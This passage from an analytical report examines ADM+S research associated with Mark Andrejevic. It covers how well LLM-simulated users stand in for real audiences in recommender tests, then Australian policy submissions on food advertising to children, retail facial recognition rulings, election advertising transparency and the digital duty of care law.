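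If the two sets are the same size, a similarity of 0.31 means they share about 47 per cent of their items. Random choice would get about 10 per cent right, for a similarity of roughly 0.05. The simulator has clearly learned something about its users, but it still picks the wrong item about half the time, and random distractors are probably easier to reject than the items a good recommender would offer. It also did better for people who bought more often, whereas a public broadcaster must also serve occasional users, about whom it knows least.

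The second test is more relevant to the project's purpose. Ma and colleagues ran seven recommendation algorithms on real and synthetic data and found broadly similar performance, but with systematic errors. Four algorithms that rely on similarities between users' choices did worse on the synthetic data, while two that follow the order of a user's choices and one that recommends whatever is popular did better. Ma and colleagues suggest that the popularity method benefited because their profiles include each user's taste for popular items, and that the simulator lacks social influence between users. An organisation that used this simulator to look for alternatives to popularity ranking would be using a test biased towards popularity.

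They also report that people high in openness got less accurate recommendations, while agreeable and conscientious people got better ones. This may be partly circular. The shoppers took no personality test, so the program infers openness from how varied a person's purchases are, and varied purchases are harder to predict whatever the buyer's personality. They also take reviewers' low neuroticism scores as a sign that they are less emotionally stable, when low neuroticism means the opposite.

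### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

The doctoral student Xinye Wanyan led two later papers on making the simulated users more realistic. In *Temporal-Aware User Behaviour Simulation with Large Language Models for Recommender Systems*, Wanyan, Hettiachchi and colleagues (2025) added information about how a person's interests change. They used MovieLens-1M, a standard set of film ratings, and asked each simulated user to rank ten films, including the one the real user had watched next. The best version put that film in the top three 48 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for an earlier simulator, RecAgent. Random ranking should succeed 30 per cent of the time, but the paper's random baseline scored 24 per cent, which suggests that small differences in the results may be noise.

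The simulated users also tended to favour films near the top of the list, so the researchers told them that position meant nothing. That makes sense for measuring taste, but real people also favour the top of a list. A broadcaster that wants to know what happens when it moves a story up the page needs simulated users who respond to position about as strongly as its audience does.

In *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models*, Wanyan, Ma and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of user profiles. They built each profile from the earliest 80 per cent of a person's history and tested it on the rest. To decide which traits mattered, they changed one at a time and checked whether the simulated user's decision changed. In one test, the simulated user had to pick out, from ten items, the three that the real person had chosen. It found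 63 per cent of them for books, 47 per cent for beauty products and 40 per cent for films, compared with 30 per cent for guessing. The figure for films fell to 37 per cent when they switched from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.1, a much newer model.

A further experiment on the film data makes the 40 per cent look even weaker. When Wanyan and colleagues gave the model no profile and told it only how popular each film was, it found 49 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two tests gave the model different information about the films. But the second result shows that a simulated user can score well without representing anyone in particular, by choosing popular films, because many people have watched them.

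Without a profile, the model gave almost every book between three and five stars, which kept the average error low but missed the books that people hated. Adding profiles made the spread of ratings more realistic but increased the errors on individual books. Wanyan and colleagues write that their method matches the real spread best across all their datasets, but in their own results an older method, Agent4Rec, matches it better for both films and books.

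Outside researchers have found the same tendency towards the average. In *SimInter*, Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues (2026) list repetitive responses, a narrow range of choices and drift towards a generic "average user" as known faults of such simulators. To address these faults, they interviewed each simulated user and had a second model check the answers for invented details. The interviewed users talked about a wider range of qualities in films than users built from statistics alone, but mentioned a narrower range of films. A simulated audience can therefore sound more varied while its choices become less so, which would be a serious problem in a study of cultural diversity.

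These results recall Andrejevic's doubts about copying a person from her records. The project he heads does not need such close copies, since a simulation can get each individual slightly wrong and still predict how an audience will respond to a new ranking. But this only works if the errors cancel out, which they do not when they all lean towards popular items.

*Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains the team's most explicit method for checking simulated users. It outlines a tutorial first taught to about 50 people at the centre's 2026 summer school. The tutorial divides a simulation into seven parts. A persona describes the user and a "contract" sets out the task. A human and a language model then carry out the same task, and a trace records what each did and why. The last three parts are verification, feedback and revision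 of the persona. In one exercise, participants play an assigned persona, choose from a list of recommendations and compare their choices with the model's. They then decide whether any difference is due to the model, a vague persona, an incomplete task description, their own acting or chance.

Ma and colleagues say that one such comparison is a diagnostic check, not statistical validation. Even many comparisons would have a limit, because the human is also playing a part. If the person and the model agree, they have read the description the same way, but the real owner of that history might have chosen differently. The method is better at exposing bias, since researchers can change a persona's education or language, keep everything else the same and see whether the choices shift for no good reason. The profiles in the 2026 Wanyan paper leave out age, gender and location, which is a sensible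 way to avoid stereotypes, but researchers therefore cannot use those simulated users to test whether a new ranking serves young or rural audiences worse.

A test of choices from a fixed list also doesn't cover everything that shapes what people watch and read. In research on music services, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A public service media perspective on the algorithmic amplification of cultural content* found that choices about the catalogue, labels and interface often explain a system's behaviour better than the algorithm does. For a more demanding test, the ABC could change the ranking for a randomly chosen part of its audience, and the team could compare what those people opened with what the simulated users had opened under the same change.

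## Policy submissions and public writing

Since 2024 Andrejevic has written or co-written at least four documents for policymakers. The facial recognition report came out of his ARC project. The other three are team papers that draw on the Australian Ad Observatory: a 2024 submission on marketing unhealthy food to children, the 2025 submission to a Senate inquiry and the 2026 report on election advertising. The policy library APO, which catalogues ADM+S papers, lists all but the Senate submission under his name. Angus led the Senate submission and the election report.

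Andrejevic is not an author of the centre's broader submissions on AI and government automation, so a recommendation from ADM+S is not necessarily one of his. Even the submissions he signed are weaker evidence of his views than an article would be, because one researcher combines contributions from several colleagues into a single text. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry*, warn that contributing authors and members of the centre do not necessarily agree with every comment or recommendation. The Senate submission, which names Andrejevic as one of 15 contributing authors, has the same disclaimer. His inclusion in that list does not show which recommendations he wrote or would defend.

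### Advertising unhealthy food to children

In early 2024 the Australian Department of Health and Aged Care was consulting on ways to limit the marketing of unhealthy food to children. According to its *Public Consultation*, the department had engaged a team led by the University of Wollongong to study the costs, benefits and feasibility of the options, and expected recommendations by mid-2024.

In their June submission (ADM+S, 2024), the researchers selected the kinds of ads in the observatory's collection that two of the department's options would ban, and described their number, targeting and themes. They offered this as evidence of the likely benefits of banning all paid online marketing of unhealthy food. In the last part, they drew on their experience with the observatory to explain how a regulator could monitor and enforce online rules.

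The observatory's lack of data on children would seriously weaken an argument for banning only ads aimed at them, but it matters less for a total ban. To enforce the narrower rule, a regulator would have to know whom each ad was meant to reach, which outsiders cannot see with dark ads, whereas a total ban would require knowing only that the ad ran. A total ban would also stop companies from paying to advertise chips to adults online.

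In its *Submission to Feasibility Study on options to limit unhealthy food marketing* (2024), the Australian Association of National Advertisers argued for keeping the advertising industry's own system, which it has run with the complaints body Ad Standards since 1997. The association writes the codes, and a community panel rules on complaints from the public. The association describes the process as impartial and in line with community standards, with a high compliance rate. But the process works only if people who would object to an ad see it, and a parent who can complain about a billboard outside a school may never see the ads on a child's phone.

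The government has since published the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Feasibility study on options to limit unhealthy food marketing to children* (2026). It is dated November 2025 and came out in May 2026, almost two years after the recommendations were due. The department describes it as an account of the available options and their feasibility and acceptability, so it does not commit the government to a ban. It covers online marketing along with broadcasting, outdoor advertising, shops, packaging and sponsorship. The inclusion of online marketing is not evidence of the centre's influence, because the department had already put forward online bans before the centre made its submission.

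### Facial recognition in shops

Andrejevic, Smith and colleagues make seven recommendations in their survey report. They want information commissioners, schools and universities to educate the public, and journalists to press the government on the role of biometrics in its Digital ID scheme. They ask federal and state governments for a task force to develop legislation, and the federal government for an advisory panel of experts and citizens. They also recommend an independent body to test products against clear standards and a national register of complaints.

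Another recommendation addresses function creep, where an organisation collects data for one purpose and then uses it for another. It would require organisations to disclose and justify each use of FRT on a national register, and to get opt-in consent for secondary uses of the data. Finally, they asked the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the federal privacy regulator, to rule on its investigation into several large retailers.

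The survey supports some of these proposals better than others. Respondents' limited knowledge of FRT is a good reason for public education, and their wish for notice and consent supports the register and the opt-in rule. But no opinion survey can show whether a new testing body would work better than a larger budget for the OAIC, so the proposals for new institutions rest mainly on the researchers' own judgement.

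The OAIC has since ruled on two retailers. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner found that the hardware chain Bunnings had broken the law by using facial recognition in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021. According to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, she found that customers had not consented, that signs were unclear and sometimes missing, and that the company lacked proper staff training and a clear data policy. She accepted that the technology could reduce violence and theft, but found that scanning thousands of people was out of proportion to the problem.

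Bunnings appealed to the Administrative Review Tribunal and won in part. Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026) date the decision to 4 February 2026 in *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*. The OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* dates it to March, which must be a mistake, since the article was published on 9 February.

The case depended on whether Bunnings needed consent to collect face data. Under the Privacy Act 1988, an organisation normally needs consent to collect such sensitive information, but there are exemptions. To decide whether one applied, both the commissioner and the tribunal considered whether FRT was a suitable and effective response to repeat offenders, whether less intrusive alternatives were available, and whether its use was proportionate. They reached different conclusions. According to the OAIC's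 *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, the tribunal gave weight to the serious violence and theft in the stores, their size and layout, and the fact that many products, such as axes and drills, could serve as weapons. It also noted the company's protections for the data.

The tribunal still upheld the findings that Bunnings had failed to notify customers properly and should have carried out a formal, documented risk assessment, as the OAIC reported on the day of the decision. It also agreed that capturing a face for even a moment counts as collecting personal information. Without that ruling, a company could have argued that the Act did not protect the great majority of shoppers, whose images the system deletes within milliseconds.

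The commissioner did not appeal, and called the decision a useful case study for retailers "rather than a green light". LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful?* likewise stresses that the decision depended closely on the circumstances at Bunnings. A bookshop with occasional shoplifting would find it much harder to meet the test. The commissioner also ruled against the department store Kmart in August 2025, and the tribunal has scheduled hearings in that case for early 2027.

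The OAIC has since ruled on the retailers, as Andrejevic and his colleagues recommended, but its investigation was already under way when they wrote the recommendation. The rulings are therefore not evidence that the OAIC acted on their report.

Respondents to the survey wanted shops to both tell people about face scanning and get their consent. Under the Bunnings decision, a shop in the same position has to tell people that it is scanning their faces but does not need their consent. On function creep, the tribunal came close to what the report recommends. It accepted FRT only for fighting crime and protecting people in the stores, so a shop could not rely on the decision to justify using the same cameras for marketing.

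The broader reforms have still not been made. Retailers have to assess each use under the Privacy Act's general rules, with updated guidance from the OAIC, and LSJ describes modernisation as long overdue. In the OAIC's surveys, the share of Australians who see FRT as one of the biggest privacy risks they face rose from 27 per cent in 2023 to 45 per cent in 2026.

### Election advertising and the Senate inquiry

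The 2026 election report also ends with five recommendations intended to make online election advertising more transparent. QUT announced the report with a call for urgent electoral law reform. In ADM+S's *2025 Australian Election Advertising on Social Media*, Angus warned that opaque campaigning could become the norm without stronger oversight.

Angus and colleagues had already made five demands in a September 2025 submission to the Senate, based on the same collection of ads from volunteers' phones. The first is a national law against misleading factual claims in political advertising. Only South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory have such laws. The researchers want the national law to cover significant third parties as well as registered parties, and want parliament to consider enforcing it year-round.

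Second, they want third-party groups to disclose their funding and donors in real time, since voters now learn who paid only months after an election. Third, the blackout on election advertising that applies to broadcasters just before polling day should also apply online. Fourth, platforms should have to classify advertisers accurately, because lobby groups can now choose their own labels, such as "non-profit". Fifth, they want long-term public funding for independent monitoring, for example through the Australian Internet Observatory, with platforms paying part of the cost.

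The evidence for disclosure and accurate labels is fairly strong. Mums for Nuclear, for example, was not on the electoral commission's transparency register despite spending money on Meta ads. Angus and colleagues write only that some groups "apparently" passed the spending thresholds for registration. They give less evidence for the blackout, and do not count the online ads that people saw after broadcasters had to stop.

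They also make a good argument from consistency. A gas company that makes a misleading climate claim in its own advertising could face action under consumer law, but business regulators may have no power to act if it pays for the same claim in an ad that looks like a community campaign.

The Senate committee investigating misinformation about climate change and energy reported in March 2026. Parliament of Australia's *The Integrity Gap* (2026) lists the committee's 21 recommendations. The seventh is that the government explore ways to fund independent monitoring, "for example, via the Australian Internet Observatory".

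This is the best-documented case of influence in Andrejevic's policy work. The submission and the recommendation both mention support to "track hidden digital influence ecosystems and provide independent transparency", and both give the same observatory as an example. The committee almost certainly took the wording from the submission. However, nothing shows which of the 16 authors wrote it, and Angus gave the centre's oral evidence (ADM+S, 2025).

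The researchers wanted sustained investment and contributions from the platforms, but the committee asked the government only to "explore funding models" and left out the idea of charging the platforms. Its recommendation does not bind the government or commit any money, and the government appears not to have formally responded by early December 2026.

The researchers also had an interest in the outcome. According to ADM+S's *Critical research shapes national response to climate and energy misinformation* (2026), the Australian Internet Observatory grew out of an ADM+S initiative, and the Ad Observatory depends on its tools. The researchers may still be right that Australia needs the Australian Internet Observatory, but the government should compare it with other ways to monitor platforms before funding it.

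Other parts of the report overlap with the submission, but its influence on them is harder to show. The committee recommended exploring greater transparency for third-party campaigns funded by commercial interests, which resembles the researchers' second demand, but it had heard calls for more transparent political funding from across the spectrum of opinion. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 6* lists ADM+S among various submitters who wanted more money for independent fact-checkers. In its release, the centre also lists school curriculums and media literacy, both subjects of recommendations, as areas it has championed, but neither was among the submission's five demands.

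The committee could not reach a majority for urging the government to pursue a truth-in-advertising law, according to the Australian Greens' *Committee report tackles the integrity gap on climate change and energy debate*.

### Submissions without Andrejevic

*ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (Bednarz, Bello y Villarino et al., 2023) has 27 authors, including Burgess and Thomas but not Andrejevic. It covers familiar risks such as bias and loss of privacy, as well as newer problems that arise when companies build generative AI into long supply chains.

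James Meese led the centre's submission to a parliamentary inquiry into social media. The submission, *Australian social media inquiry* (2024), names 16 contributors and again does not include Andrejevic, although it describes the use of data donation to find harmful and possibly illegal ads. His research probably reached the inquiry through colleagues, including Albarrán-Torres and Fordyce, who had studied gambling ads with him. The submission also reports that facial recognition is of limited use for checking people's ages.

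Two submissions concern automation in government. In October 2024 Weatherall and colleagues argued that the law should govern what agencies do, whichever technology they use, and pointed out that Robodebt did not involve AI. In February 2025 seven researchers, not including Andrejevic, asked for an independent body to monitor and enforce standards across government, and for transparency requirements when agencies buy automated systems, according to ADM+S's *Call for a more comprehensive regulatory framework for automated decision-making* (2025).

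The government's reply to that consultation was noncommittal. In an August 2025 update to *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), the Attorney-General's Department reported that it had received more than 40 submissions and would use the feedback in responding to the robodebt royal commission, which had called for a consistent legal framework. With so many contributors, it would be difficult to trace any eventual law to one of them.

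The centre's 2026 brief, *Digital duty of care for online safety and platform accountability in Australia*, is closer to Andrejevic's own concerns. A digital duty of care requires online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The brief attributes the work to researchers at Melbourne, Sydney, QUT and Queensland, and does not mention Andrejevic or Monash. The researchers describe two models, one requiring platforms to assess and reduce risks and the other requiring them to actively create a safe and healthy environment. They also call for a national platform observatory to track how algorithms target and select content for Australians.

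*Australia wants a 'digital duty of care'* (Weatherall, Angus and Carah, 2026) makes the public case for checking up on platforms. Andrejevic did not co-write it, and he was not on the panel about the duty at the centre's annual symposium in October, even though Monash hosted the event (ADM+S, *Automation and the future of human and planetary health*, 2026).

On 25 November 2026, Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which allows fines in the billions of dollars (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). Platforms will have to write annual risk assessments and let users opt out of algorithmic feeds, according to Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026). A risk assessment that a platform writes about itself is still self-disclosure. In an article ADM+S republished in October, Henry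 Fraser and Raffaele Ciriello wrote that the bill also provided for monitoring by the online safety regulator eSafety and testing by researchers. Monitoring and testing come closer to observability, though how close will depend on the data researchers can obtain.

### The public case for outside oversight

Andrejevic has made his case to the public mainly in joint articles. It starts from the problem of dark ads, which he and his Monash colleagues had raised by 2021. In February 2025, Angus and Andrejevic cited Meta's retreat from fact-checking and argued that it was unrealistic to expect platforms to solve the problem by policing content effectively on their own initiative, particularly in a country like Australia. They proposed independent data donation tools instead.

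Andrejevic and his co-authors extended the argument in their April 2025 election article, which ADM+S also published. They wrote that ads were only "the tip of the iceberg" because much political persuasion happens through influencers, recommendations and ordinary news coverage, and platforms do not have to share this content with researchers. The point is fair, but it also counts against their own remedy, since MOAT records only ads.

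There is a reasonable case for leaving more of the work to industry. Platforms hold complete records of who saw which ad, whereas the 2025 election study covered 106 phones. A code of practice is also quicker to change than a law. But the Senate committee heard strong criticism of the current arrangement. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 9* records the view that the voluntary code on misinformation lets platforms "mark their own homework". Legally required ad libraries, with outside audits, would use the platforms' better data without relying on their goodwill. A smaller panel of volunteers could then check whether the libraries were complete.

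In their Senate submission, Angus and colleagues ask for public research funding, better-resourced regulators and contributions from platforms, but they do not estimate the cost. They insist that the platforms' money must not affect the independence of the findings, but do not explain how to ensure this. A levy that the government collects and distributes would be safer than direct grants from Meta or Google.

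Better monitoring can also reduce people's privacy. Researchers need to know the incomes of people who see lenders' ads to show whether lenders target the poor, and a larger panel would mean more such records. Andrejevic has spent much of his career criticising this kind of data collection. His team's tools differ from commercial tracking because volunteers agree to take part and the tools keep only the ads. These safeguards work well for a few thousand volunteers, but a permanent national observatory would also need firm limits on how long it keeps the data and who else can use them.

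The free speech objection applies mainly to the proposed truth-in-advertising law. *Dissenting report from Senator Ralph Babet* argues that governments should not decide what is true and that misinformation laws would catch legitimate dissent. It quotes Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, on how hard it is to define misinformation narrowly enough in legislation. Babet weakens his case by using it to defend claims that there is no climate crisis, but the definition problem is real, and the committee's majority also warned against silencing debate. Limiting the law to demonstrably false statements of fact would help, though many of the ads the researchers criticise mislead by leaving things out.

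Disclosure rules largely avoid this problem, since nobody has to judge whether an ad is true to require that it name who paid for it. They can still discourage speech, because someone who gives A$50 to an unpopular cause may have good reason to stay anonymous. Requiring disclosure only for donations above a set amount would protect that person and still reveal the main backers of a group like Mums for Nuclear.
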